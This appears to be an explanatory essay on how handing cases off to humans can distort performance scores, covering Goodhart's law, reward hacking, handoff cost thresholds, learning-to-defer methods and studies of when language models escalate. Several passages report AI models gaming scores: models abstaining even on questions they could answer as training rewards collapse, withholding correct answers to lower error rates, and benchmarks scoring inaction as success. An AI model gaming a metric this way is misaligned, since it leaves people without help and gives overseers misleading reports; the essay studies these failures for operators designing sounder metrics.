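# When handing off to a human becomes a way to game a metric

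## How a handoff can distort a score

In many services, whoever meets a case first may pass it on. A bank clerk sends a disputed charge to the fraud desk, or a chatbot connects an angry customer to a person. The first handler, human or software, is the agent. Passing the case to a human, or to a more expert human, is a handoff, and a case the agent finishes itself is a kept case. Organisations score agents on measures such as accuracy and speed, and the scores affect pay, contracts and (for AI systems) training. Each score needs a rule for counting handed-off cases, and together these rules make up the handoff accounting. If handed-off cases are left out of the score, an agent can raise it by handing off too many. If each handoff loses points, the agent may score better by keeping cases it should hand off.

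### The parties and the terms

Five parties have a stake in these rules. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, that involved four of them. In August 2024 an AI system (the agent) handled routine customer chats while a human worker (the receiving human) watched each one, ready to take over. The customer could rate the chat afterwards from one to five. Alibaba was the operator, the organisation that runs the service and decides how to score it. The fifth party is the vendor, an outside company that sells the agent to the operator. In this case Alibaba had developed its own agent. The parties do not all benefit when the same number goes up. For instance, a vendor paid per automated conversation gains whenever a conversation ends without a human, whether or not the customer got any help.

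People who build AI agents mostly call a handoff an "escalation". In one case from *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026), a model predicts whether a lender would approve a loan application, then either acts on the prediction or sends the file to a human. Acting on a wrong prediction results in an error, while escalating takes human labour. Call centres say "transfer", and machine-learning researchers say "deferral". In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study of AI-assisted diagnosis, the software could withhold its less reliable predictions about pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, leaving the clinician to judge without them.

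Abstention differs from all of these because nobody in particular takes over the case. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) imagine someone who has had an accident and asks a friend how long the law allows for a claim. If the friend knows the law only from television, they should say "I don't know", which leaves the question with the person who asked it. An abstention can still become a handoff. Under the *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a specification for workspaces that people and AI agents share, an agent with conflicting evidence declares that it abstains, and a coordinating program then escalates the case to a suitable person.

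The usual measures of an agent that may decline cases are its coverage (the share of all cases it keeps) and its error rate on the cases it keeps. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) argues that once somebody else decides the declined cases, the output of the whole system is what counts. Much of the trouble with handoff scores comes from reporting only the agent's own results after a human has joined the system.

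Even a plain count of handoffs depends on definitions. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a live trial of a new version of a conversational assistant. The developers counted a "hard" escalation when a reply routed the user to a human at the user's request, and a "soft" one when a reply only offered to. Hard escalations fell from 5.60% to 3.08% of replies, and soft ones from 9.56% to 2.49%. But the rate at which users reached a human fell only from 8.56% to 8.20%. The assistant mostly just mentioned humans less often, so an operator who used the escalation rate to measure staff workload would have overestimated the savings.

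### Goodhart's law

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Some employees at the IRS, the US tax agency, both answer the phone and work through taxpayers' letters. According to the National Taxpayer Advocate (2026), who heads a watchdog office inside the agency, the IRS used to set high targets for its phone measure and staffed the phones heavily to meet them. Employees spent over a million hours a year waiting for calls while paper cases piled up. When the IRS lowered the target somewhat, taxpayers with paper cases benefited, and service on the measured phone lines declined only modestly.

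Researchers in machine learning call the corresponding problem reward hacking, and Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave it a formal definition. Take two ways of behaving, π and π′, a proxy score and a true objective. The proxy is hackable if some such pair exists with

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′),

where J is the expected total under each measure. Moving from π to π′ then improves the score and makes the real outcome worse. One of their examples is a university that rejects its best-qualified applicants in order to look more selective.

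### Four distortions

A handoff can create this kind of gap in four ways. Each produces a metric sink, a way for cases the agent would probably fail to drop out of its score without anyone having solved them.

The simplest way for a handoff to distort a score is to remove the case from the denominator. The IRS phone measure, called Level of Service, covered one group of phone lines and left out calls that went to automated answers (a handoff in reverse, from human to machine) and callers who hung up before joining a queue. For the 2026 filing season it stood at 73%, while staff answered 21% of all calls to the agency, 9.9 million out of 48.1 million. The lower figure overstates the failure, since an automated answer is enough for some callers. But staff answered only 19% of calls to one of the busiest lines outside the measure, which served people whose tax returns the IRS had stopped on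 suspicion of identity theft. The IRS replaced Level of Service with another measure, the Assistor Service Rate, in January 2026, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *The IRS Does Not Accurately Measure the Quality of Telephone Service*. The National Taxpayer Advocate still gave the older figure for that season.

Language models can shrink the denominator just as easily by declining to answer. Zong and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini was wrong on 53% of the questions it answered in one factual set. When they asked it to say "I don't know" if uncertain, the figure dropped to 22%, but the model answered only 29% of the questions. They then made it guess at the rest and found that it had withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right. A small Llama model given the same instruction answered 0.2% of the questions. Stronger models do this too. In *Arctic Questions, Missing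 Answers* (2026), ChatGPT Astra was the most accurate of eight models when it answered, but it declined 63% of the questions that had a correct option on the list.

A scoring rule can also give zero for a handoff and a negative score for a failure, so an agent that loses points on average can raise its total by doing nothing. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, trained models under a rule that gave +1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model stopped answering even questions it knew, although a rational agent would have kept answering them. On 500 held-out questions within its ability, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 in ten training steps, yet it still got 94% to 97% of answers right when forced to respond. Harder questions in the training mix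 caused the drop, since the model kept answering when the researchers switched off the reward signal from those questions.

During such a collapse, the average reward rises towards zero, so the training curve looks like progress. The researchers built their mix so that answering everything would lose points on average, as their theory requires, and a gentler mix might not collapse. But heavy penalties have had a similar effect elsewhere. In the most extreme examples from *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), models trained with an error penalty of 10 always abstained on problems that models without the penalty solved 85% to 100% of the time.

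A handoff can also distort a time-based score by stopping the clock. The US Social Security Administration offers a callback to anyone whose estimated wait exceeds five minutes, and it counts each caller who accepts as having waited zero minutes. For September 2025 it reported an average wait of 7 minutes. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025) puts the average at 19 minutes for callers who stayed on the line and about 62 minutes for those who took a callback. Over the fiscal year, 23.8 million callers received callbacks and 9.3 million held, so many of the waits in the average were zeros. The average also excludes the waits of another 25 million calls that ended without service. The auditors found the published figures accurate by the agency's definitions, and the service had improved. An AI agent's response time has the same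 problem if the measurement ends at the transfer and the customer then waits in another queue.

The fourth distortion occurs when the AI's failure counts against the worker who takes over. Taobao's customers rated each chat once, at the end, so after a takeover the rating covered the AI's part as well as the worker's. Wang and colleagues found that workers preserved service quality when they took over a technical problem that the AI could not solve. They did much worse when the monitoring software called them in because the customer had become frustrated. This was partly their own doing, since they sent fewer messages in those chats and were slower to look for solutions. But the frustration had built up before they arrived, and an operator who ranked workers by average rating would blame them for all of it.

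Alibaba paid workers for these chats by volume and applied its quality multiplier only to chats outside the AI's scope. This protected workers from being penalized for failures they inherited, but it also gave them little to gain from fixing them. Pay cannot explain why workers put less effort into helping frustrated customers than customers with technical problems, because the same pay rule covered both.

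### When handing off costs points

Penalizing an agent for every handoff creates the opposite problem. If the agent loses one point for either a handoff or an error, it has no reason to hand off anything, because it scores better on average by attempting even a case it has a one-in-ten chance of solving. The customer gets a wrong answer or a long conversation that resolves nothing. This is over-persistence, continuing after the evidence shows that outside help is needed. Its counterpart is premature handoff, giving up a case before making reasonable attempts or when the agent could have finished it. According to DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, an agent that fails to escalate spreads its errors at scale, while one that always escalates saves no human work.

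A scoring rule can encourage over-persistence even if it doesn't cover handoffs. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, point out that ordinary coding benchmarks score a lucky guess at a missing requirement the same as an answer obtained by asking. They took coding and database tasks, removed or muddled three to five essential facts in each, and gave the models a tool for asking a simulated human questions. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks within three tries when it was given every fact, but 39% when it had to notice the gaps and ask. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 86% to 5%.

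Newer models have since replaced both. The experiment also shows only that the models asked too few questions or asked them badly, not that benchmark scoring had taught them to. The scoring explanation seems plausible to some critics of benchmarks and is hard to test from outside the labs. But the same researchers did show that incentives can have the opposite effect, since rewarding well-aimed questions made a 32-billion-parameter model ask better questions and finish more tasks.

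### A hundred cases

A small example shows how the two faults affect common scores. An agent receives 100 cases. It is right 95% of the time on the 70 easy ones and 50% of the time on the 30 hard ones. If it hands off none of them, it will average 66.5 correct answers on the easy cases and 15 on the hard ones, for an accuracy of 81.5%. The table compares this policy with two others. Its last column gives the containment rate, the share of conversations that end without reaching a human, whether or not the problem was solved.

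| Policy | Cases kept | Expected errors among them | Accuracy on kept cases | Containment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 100 | 18.5 | 81.5% | 100% |
| Hand off the 30 hard cases | 70 | 3.5 | 95% | 70% |
| Hand off the 30 hard cases and 50 easy ones | 20 | 1 | 95% | 20% |

The agent is equally able in all three rows. Its accuracy on the cases it keeps rises from 81.5% to 95% when it hands off the hard ones, and stays at 95% when it also hands off most of the easy ones. This score therefore doesn't distinguish a careful agent from one that avoids work. On containment, the agent that never hands off ranks first despite its 18.5 errors.

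Kept-case accuracy can even rank the idler, which hands off 80 cases, above a fairly careful agent. Suppose the careful agent hands off 28 of the hard cases and keeps two. It gets 67.5 of 72 right, or 93.75%, and still ranks lower. If the receiving human makes no mistakes, the idler's 52 extra handoffs prevent 3.5 errors. Unless preventing one error is worth about 15 extra handoffs, the operator is worse off with the higher-scoring agent, and the two agents form the kind of pair that Skalse and colleagues' definition requires. Keeping few cases also makes a perfect record more likely by chance. An agent that keeps only five easy cases has a 77% chance of one, against about 3% for an agent that keeps all 70.

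Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined τ-bench, which tests AI agents on simulated customer service. An agent that returned nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks and beat an agent running on GPT-4o. Some of the tasks were deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the benchmark scored inaction as correct. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that doing nothing satisfies only 5 of the benchmark's 115 retail tasks.

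A needless transfer can hide in the same place. In an airline test from *XYEval* (2026), a customer demanded compensation for a flight that had already landed. The AI agent checked the booking, established that policy forbade a refund and said that the flight had gone ahead. The customer then insisted on a supervisor, and the agent transferred the call. Neither a firm refusal nor a transfer changes the booking, so a scorer that looked only at the airline's database could not separate them. (An operator that grants every request for a supervisor would call this transfer correct, so the verdict depends on the policy too.)

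### Gaming without a schemer

A clerk may knowingly transfer a difficult caller to protect a monthly average, but most of the distortions above don't require that intent. Skalse and colleagues use "optimising" for any search process that tends to move towards behaviour with a higher proxy score. Gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains a neural network, is such a process, so the model that stopped answering within ten steps didn't need a plan to protect its score. Pay can select behaviour in a similar way. If the clerks who transfer most also earn the best bonuses, they are more likely to stay, and new colleagues learn the job from them.

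The clerk's intent matters when an operator decides how to treat the clerk, but it doesn't affect the score, because the same cases are missing from the denominator either way. An operator can also find the fault without establishing motives, by counting a case that the agent would have solved as a handoff and seeing whether the score goes down. With the hundred cases above, accuracy on kept cases stays at 95%.

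## Working out when a handoff is right

None of the scores in the hundred-case example includes the cost of an error or of the receiving human's time. An operator that knows both costs can work out which cases the agent should hand off, and then check whether a scoring rule rewards the agent for handing off those cases.

### The basic threshold

Suppose that a handoff costs c in human time, that an error costs w, and that a case the agent gets right costs nothing. Assume for now that the receiving human never makes a mistake. If the agent has probability p of being right, keeping the case costs (1 − p)w on average and handing it off costs c. The handoff is cheaper when

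c < (1 − p)w, or equivalently p < 1 − c/w.

The agent should hand off when its probability of being right is below 1 − c/w, the handoff threshold. If an error is four times as bad as a handoff, the threshold is 75%. An agent that is exactly 75% sure will be wrong one time in four, so keeping four such cases is as bad as handing them all off. The threshold rises to 90% when an error is ten times as bad as a handoff and drops to 50% when it is twice as bad. In a yes-or-no task, the likelier answer is right at least half the time, so the agent should keep every case if an error is less than twice as bad as a handoff.

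The rule goes back to C. K. Chow's work on pattern recognition, where a machine may reject an unclear input instead of guessing. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow described the best rejection rule and showed that the error rate can be calculated from how the rejection rate changes with the threshold. This works because the threshold determines how many more rejections it takes to prevent one error. At a confidence threshold of 75%, raising the threshold slightly rejects inputs the machine gets wrong a quarter of the time, so four more rejections prevent one error. At 95%, preventing one error takes twenty more rejections. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of later work, adds a penalty for correct predictions, though researchers usually set it to zero.

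DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju proved that 1 − c/w is the only threshold that minimises expected cost for an agent that knows its true chance of being right. Strictly, it is the only one if some cases fall close to it. The hundred-case example has no cases between 50% and 95%, so every threshold in that range leads to the same decisions.

The full-case cost adds together errors and human time across all cases, both kept and handed off. The table gives it for the three policies compared earlier, counting each handoff as 1 and each error as 4.

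| Policy | Cost of errors | Cost of human time | Full-case cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 74 | 0 | 74 |
| Hand off the 30 hard cases | 14 | 30 | 44 |
| Hand off the 30 hard cases and 50 easy ones | 4 | 80 | 84 |

The agent that hands off most of its easy cases tied for the best accuracy on the cases it kept, but it had the worst full-case cost of the three agents, worse even than the agent that never hands off.

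### When the human can be wrong

If the human is right with probability h, a handoff costs c for the time plus (1 − h)w for the human's own errors. It is cheaper than keeping the case when

c + (1 − h)w < (1 − p)w, or equivalently p < h − c/w.

With h at 95% and an error still counting as much as four handoffs, the threshold falls from 75% to 70%. A handoff is worthwhile only if the human is more accurate than the agent by at least c/w, which is 25 percentage points here. The full-case figures in the table become 74, 50 and 100.

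Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derived the same rule for a small language model that can pass its work to a larger one, and tested the pair on 257 programming tasks. The larger model solved 80.9% of all tasks but only 55.7% of those the smaller one failed. The h in the formula should therefore be measured on the cases the human (or here the larger model) receives, because an average over all tasks gives the wrong threshold.

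Setting the handoff threshold from the larger model's overall success rate produces too many handoffs when they are expensive and too few when they are cheap. Shaikh's figures imply that the larger model solved about 96% of the tasks that the smaller one could also solve. Suppose that the larger model's chance of success depends only on whether the smaller model would have succeeded. If a handoff costs a quarter as much as an error, the smaller model should then hand off when its confidence is below 52%, but the overall rate sets the threshold at 56%. If a handoff costs only a twentieth as much, the threshold should be 85%, but the overall rate sets it at 76%.

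Human accuracy also changes over a working day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy scans they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. If h drops by 11 points, so does the threshold, and the agent should keep more cases until the human recovers. The paper presents a system that adjusts its handoffs to the human's recent record. In tests with simulated humans, it made better use of the human than systems that ignore time.

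A new handoff rule can change h, because it changes the mix of cases that people see. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three standard methods on chest X-rays, with each set to hand off about 10% of the scans. The methods handed off between 38% and 48% of the scans that showed a collapsed lung, which was rare in the training data. In another experiment, 226 people each sorted 150 images of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. People whose images came mostly from one class made more mistakes on that class than people who saw a more balanced set. Exploratory analysis suggested that they had expected a more even mix and began to doubt their correct answers. Trained radiologists may be less affected, but an operator that moves the threshold should still measure h again.

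### Learning to defer

The rules above take the agent's predictions as given and choose only the threshold. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed training a predictor and a deferral rule together, an approach they called learning to defer. Let f(x) be the predictor's answer to case x, m the human's answer and y the right one. The deferral rule r(x) equals 1 for a handoff and 0 for a kept case. In the form used by Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, with a fee for human time, the loss is

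L(f, r) = E[ (1 − r(x)) · 1{f(x) ≠ y} + r(x) · (1{m ≠ y} + c(x)) ].

Here E is the average over cases, 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, and c(x) is the fee for handing off case x, on a scale where an error counts as 1. The loss counts the agent's errors on kept cases, and the human's errors plus the fee on deferred ones. It includes every case, so it is the average full-case cost in another notation.

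The loss is lowest when the predictor always picks the most probable answer and the system defers whenever

P(m = y | x) − c(x) > max P(y | x),

where the maximum runs over the possible answers. This is the rule p < h − c/w again, with h and p both specific to the case.

Earlier methods applied the same penalty to every rejection. Madras and colleagues showed that this amounts to assuming the human's expected loss is the same on every case, because a constant loss can be folded into the penalty. They give the example of a model that is unreliable on melanomas without pigment. If it deferred based only on its confidence, it would pass them all to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the model should answer despite its low confidence.

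Developers cannot train a neural network on this loss directly. Training nudges the network's weights in whichever direction lowers the loss, but a count of errors usually stays the same after a small nudge, and when it does change, it jumps. Developers therefore need a surrogate, a smooth loss that stands in for the real one. The surrogate should also be consistent, meaning that a network that minimises it makes the same decisions as the optimal rule. The loss that Madras and colleagues used was not consistent, and when Mozannar and Sontag adapted it to an image-recognition task, the system learned never to defer. The predictor's loss on its training images shrank to zero while the expert's stayed constant, so training never favoured deferring.

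Mozannar and Sontag's own surrogate treats "defer" as one more possible answer. The network scores every answer and the option to defer, then converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. If s(y) is the share of the right answer and s(defer) the share of deferring, the loss on one case, leaving out the fee, is

−log s(y) − 1{m = y} · log s(defer).

The first term raises the share of the right answer. The second raises the share of deferring, but only on training cases that the human got right. At the minimum, each answer's share is its probability of being right divided by 1 + h, where h is the human's probability of being right, and the share of deferring is h divided by 1 + h. Because the shares have the same divisor, comparing them always gives the same decision as comparing the probabilities. For instance, if the best answer has a 70% chance of being right and the human a 90% chance,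 the shares are 0.37 and 0.47, so the system defers.

Leaving out the fee can make a big difference. Mozannar and Sontag tested their method on small photographs, with a simulated human who made mistakes at the rates of real annotators. The combined system classified 96.3% of the images correctly. A simpler method, which trains one model to classify and another to predict the human's errors and then compares their confidence, got 95.1%. But the combined system handed off 48% of the images, while the simpler method handed off 21%. That is about 23 extra handoffs for each error prevented, so the simpler method is better unless preventing an error is worth more than 23 handoffs.

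Joint training lets a small predictor concentrate on the cases that the human handles badly. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, consider this a weakness in practice because a jointly trained predictor is worst at the cases it expects to hand off, and it has to answer them itself when staff are away. They train the two parts separately. The objection seems strong for services whose staffing varies and weaker where a human is always on duty.

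### Biased confidence

All these rules assume that the agent knows p. Suppose instead that its estimate is too high by a constant amount μ. It hands off when p + μ is below the threshold, which is the same as handing off when p is below the threshold minus μ. An agent that overrates itself by ten points and aims for 75% really hands off below 65%, while one that underrates itself by ten points hands off below 85%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju proved that expected cost rises with the size of the bias, whichever way it points. (An unbiased agent can still apply the wrong threshold, and language models differ widely in the ones they use.)

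The waste can grow faster than the bias. In an example with 100 cases, the true p is spread evenly between 50% and 100%, an error is as bad as four handoffs, and the human is always right. An agent with a ten-point bias gets the handoff decision wrong in 20 cases, which wastes the equivalent of 4 handoffs. With a twenty-point bias, it gets 40 decisions wrong and wastes the equivalent of 16, because the extra cases lie further from the threshold, where each wrong decision wastes more.

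An operator that knows about a constant bias can cancel it by moving the threshold. Biases that vary with the kind of case are harder to fix. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of input. This worked better than Chow's rule on remote-sensing images.

An agent that is confidently wrong does the most damage. Shaikh simulated a small model in which some failing tasks produced the same signals as successful ones. As the proportion of failures disguised this way rose from zero to 30%, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The handoff rate also fell, from 47% to 37%, because the disguised failures looked safe for the agent to keep. An operator watching only the handoff rate might have mistaken this for progress.

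Calibration alone is not enough either. The agent in the hundred-case example could report 81.5% confidence in every case and be perfectly calibrated, because it would be right in 81.5% of them. But with a threshold of 75% it would never hand off a case, and with a perfect human on call its full-case cost would be 74 instead of 44. Shaikh recommends judging confidence by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better, and the score improves when an agent can tell easy cases from hard ones. It is 0.151 for the agent that always reports 81.5% and 0.108 for one that reports 95% on easy cases and 50% on hard ones.

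### Stopping in mid-task

An agent working on a long problem can hand off at any point. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied language models that can stop partway through their reasoning. At each step the model estimates the value of continuing, which for a task scored as right or wrong is its chance of eventually succeeding. It stops when that estimate drops below the value of the fallback. The value of a human fallback is h − c/w on the same scale. The researchers proved that, with exact estimates, this rule never does worse on average than finishing every task. It can do worse than waiting until a fixed later point to decide, because some attempts recover after looking hopeless early on.

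Shaikh also counts the cost of the work still to be done. If each step costs k and n steps remain, the agent that compares only "hand off now" with "finish the task" should use the threshold

h − c/w + nk/w.

The threshold leaves out steps already taken, since they count the same either way. It is highest at the start, when the agent has learned least about its chances, and it doesn't account for what the agent would find out by working a little longer. In Shaikh's simulation, the small model began each task with a 60% chance of success, while the threshold at the first step was 83%. It gave up on 62% of the tasks immediately.

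A better rule compares handing off now with taking one more step and then deciding again. The operator can compute the handoff threshold by working backwards from the last step, where it is h − c/w. In the simulation, the threshold stayed between 2% and 8% for most of the task and jumped to 75% at the end. With this rule, the small model handed off 40% of tasks instead of 68%, and overall accuracy rose from 93.4% to 96.0%. Shaikh assumed that the larger model was equally reliable on every task, so the exact accuracies mean little, but they illustrate the value of waiting when another step uses few resources.

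In customer service, another step makes the conversation longer and often uses up the customer's patience. The customer's frustration may also lower h, as it seems to have done on Taobao. Both are reasons to hand off sooner than the simulation suggests.

In the programming test with real models, Shaikh used a single fixed threshold throughout each task. The pair reached about 75% accuracy with 30% less computation than when the smaller model finished every attempt before the handoff decision. But at the start of a task, the estimate of success was barely better than chance at distinguishing future successes from failures. It improved as the work went on, so the earliest handoffs were based on the least reliable estimates.

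Davidov and colleagues report much of their evidence as accuracy on the problems that the model finished. Phi-3 solved 16% of a set of hard mathematics problems. When it abandoned 90% of them, it got 64% of the rest right, compared with 34% for baseline methods at the same abandonment rate. Out of 100 problems, Phi-3 would then get about 6 right instead of 16. Leaving aside the computation saved, stopping so often is worthwhile only if the fallback is worth more than about 0.11 of a correct answer on each abandoned problem. A competent human's help would easily be worth more than that if the fee were small, while a plain refusal might be worth nothing. The researchers' formal objective accounts for this by crediting every abandoned problem with the value of the fallback.

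### Inputs that organisations often lack

To use these formulas, an operator needs the cost of an error, the human's accuracy on the cases handed over and a calibrated estimate of the agent's own accuracy. Many organisations have none of them.

Operators often have to guess how bad an error is, and the answer varies from case to case. Alves and colleagues point out that people generally consider a false alarm in medicine less harmful than a missed disease, yet much of the research on deferral treats all errors as equally bad. If h is 95%, an operator who thinks an error is three to six times as bad as a handoff could set the threshold anywhere from 62% to 78%. Even c is hard to estimate when each handoff lengthens the queue for the next.

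An operator can also use the formula to find the error cost that its current threshold implies. If it hands off every case below a threshold τ, it is treating each error as costing c/(h − τ). For example, if a bank's staff are right 95% of the time and its chatbot hands off below 90% confidence, the bank is treating one error as costing as much as twenty handoffs. If its managers find that figure absurd, they have a reason to move the threshold, even if they can't say exactly what an error costs.

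Measuring the human's accuracy requires a right answer that doesn't come from the same human. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju define the right answer as the human's own preference, so in their model the human can't be wrong. That suits a task like recommending films. For a disputed bank charge, someone has to find out later what happened, and many organisations close the case without doing so.

The agent's accuracy is hardest to learn on the cases it keeps. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a system in which only an expert's review reveals whether the AI's answer was right. Nobody reviews the kept cases, so all the evidence about the AI's accuracy comes from the cases it hands off. If the system's early estimate of that accuracy is too high at some confidence level, it may start keeping every case at that level and never receive the evidence that would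 correct the estimate. The paper's algorithm therefore starts with a pessimistic estimate and hands off more cases than it otherwise would until enough reviews have come in. An operator that penalises every handoff from the first day discourages the handoffs that would show how accurate the agent is.

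## Measuring how an agent hands off now

The formulas above give the threshold an agent should use, but not the one it uses now. An operator should measure the current threshold before changing any scoring rule, because a penalty on handoffs may improve an agent that gives up too early but will worsen one that never gives up. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured how sure a language model must be before it acts on its own prediction. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, tested whether coding agents ask for help once they are stuck. An operator can repeat both procedures on its own cases.

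### Finding the threshold

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight language models cases where people's decisions were already on record. The models predicted whether a guest would keep a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. In the first turn of each test, the model made a prediction and gave one sentence of reasoning. In the second, it chose whether to act on the prediction or escalate.

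A model may escalate often because it rates its predictions as unreliable, or because it acts only when nearly certain. To separate these explanations, the researchers stated the accuracy in the prompt. In one loan prompt, for example, they told the model that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The figure differed between groups of cases, so the researchers could plot each model's escalation rate against the stated accuracy. They fitted a straight line to the points and used it to find the model's implicit threshold, which is the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. The last column of the table uses the earlier formula to show how serious an error would have to be to justify that threshold, assuming the human is always right.

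| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost of an error that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 handoffs |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 handoffs |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 handoffs |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 handoffs |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 handoffs |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 handoffs |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | no finite cost |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | no finite cost |

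A threshold over 100% means that the fitted line is still above 50% when the stated accuracy reaches 100%. Size doesn't predict caution. The larger Qwen model has a threshold 25 points higher than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini's is 38 points lower than the smaller GPT-5-nano's. An operator that swaps one model for another in the same family could therefore see its handoff rate change sharply without changing the scoring rules.

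All eight models escalated less as the stated accuracy rose, but for several of them the decline was uneven, so a single threshold only roughly summarizes their behavior. In another test, with ethical dilemmas for self-driving cars, the models escalated 68% to 100% of cases and mostly ignored the accuracy figure. The thresholds in the table may therefore not apply to very different kinds of decisions.

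### Finding the confidence

The researchers then ran the cases without the accuracy figures. Suppose a model now escalates 30% of loan cases, the same share it escalated when the stated accuracy was 85%. It is acting as if its predictions were right 85% of the time. If they are right only 70% of the time, it is overconfident by 15 percentage points.

By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and case group. Confidence and threshold were largely independent. Mixtral 8x7B's behavior implied 97% confidence, yet it had one of the two highest thresholds. A scoring rule that pushed it to hand off less would reduce its excessive caution but would not correct its overconfidence.

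Averages can hide large errors. GPT-5-mini's estimated confidence averaged 80%, close to its real accuracy of 78%. But its confidence was 38 points too low on one group of loan cases and 27 points too high on one group of Wikipedia comments. An operator should therefore measure confidence separately for each type of case.

The confidence estimates are probably less reliable than the thresholds. They depend on the assumption that removing the accuracy figure changes only the model's confidence. Where a curve rises and falls, the same escalation rate can also match more than one accuracy.

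### Telling the model what an error costs

None of these prompts gave any indication of how bad a wrong action was compared with an escalation. The researchers next added a sentence saying that a wrong action was four times as bad, which puts the best threshold for acting at 75% confidence. They also varied how much the model reasoned before deciding, and counted how often it made the better choice under that ratio.

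Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly 62.0% of the time with neither change, 63.9% with the cost sentence, 61.9% with extended reasoning and 78.8% with both. With reasoning alone, its predictions improved but it escalated less. GPT-5-mini rose from 64.7% to 75.8% with the cost sentence, 73.2% with more reasoning and 87.1% with both. The starting figures show how poorly the models' default behaviour would suit this operator, not how well they reason about costs, since nobody had told them the costs. These results cover only two models, and the reasoning runs used only 50 cases per condition.

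Fine-tuning worked even better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that showed how to read the accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with the cost of escalating. Afterwards, the model chose correctly in 98% to 100% of cases, including on film recommendations, which were not in its training data.

Without the accuracy figure, the score fell to about 84%. The model made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and then did the arithmetic correctly. Even 84% overstates its ability, because the estimate doesn't always affect the decision. If an error counts fifty times as much as a handoff, the threshold is 98%, and any estimate between 75% and 85% leads to the same decision. When an error counted four times as much as a handoff, the estimate did matter, and the model chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time. Training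 had taught it to use an accuracy figure but not to estimate one. An operator that has measured its agent's accuracy on each type of case can put the figure in the prompt, but other operators cannot expect the same gain.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) gives another reason for caution. Twelve versions of small open models answered factual questions under a rule that scored 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining. A model that follows this rule answers only when its chance of being right is above t. At t = 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain", they abstained on 91%. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by less than one point, when it should have raised it.

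Two larger models in the same study, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did respond to the threshold when the prompt stated the probability that an answer was right. When they had to judge their own answers, raising t changed their abstention rates by only about three points. A test that supplies accuracy figures, like the one above, can therefore make an agent look more responsive to costs than it will be in use. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports a similar failure, in which models kept answering almost every question as the penalty for errors rose, even when abstaining on most of them would have scored better.

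Larger models may do better. Moon cites earlier work in which four frontier models abstained more as the threshold t rose, although at high thresholds they still scored worse than a model that always abstains. That work measured abstentions rather than handoffs. The jump from 20% to 91% suggests that the two-turn test may overstate how often a model hands off in service, because the second turn explicitly offers the choice.

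### Agents that get stuck

Chen and colleagues built a benchmark called ImpasseBench to see what coding agents do when they discover halfway through a task that they cannot finish alone. They took 102 solvable software repairs and interfered with the working environment in one of twelve ways. Six were persistent barriers that only outside help could remove, such as a source folder that the agent could read but not change. Three let the agent write a repair but not test it. Two were temporary faults that cleared after a retry or two. In the last, the reported bug was already absent.

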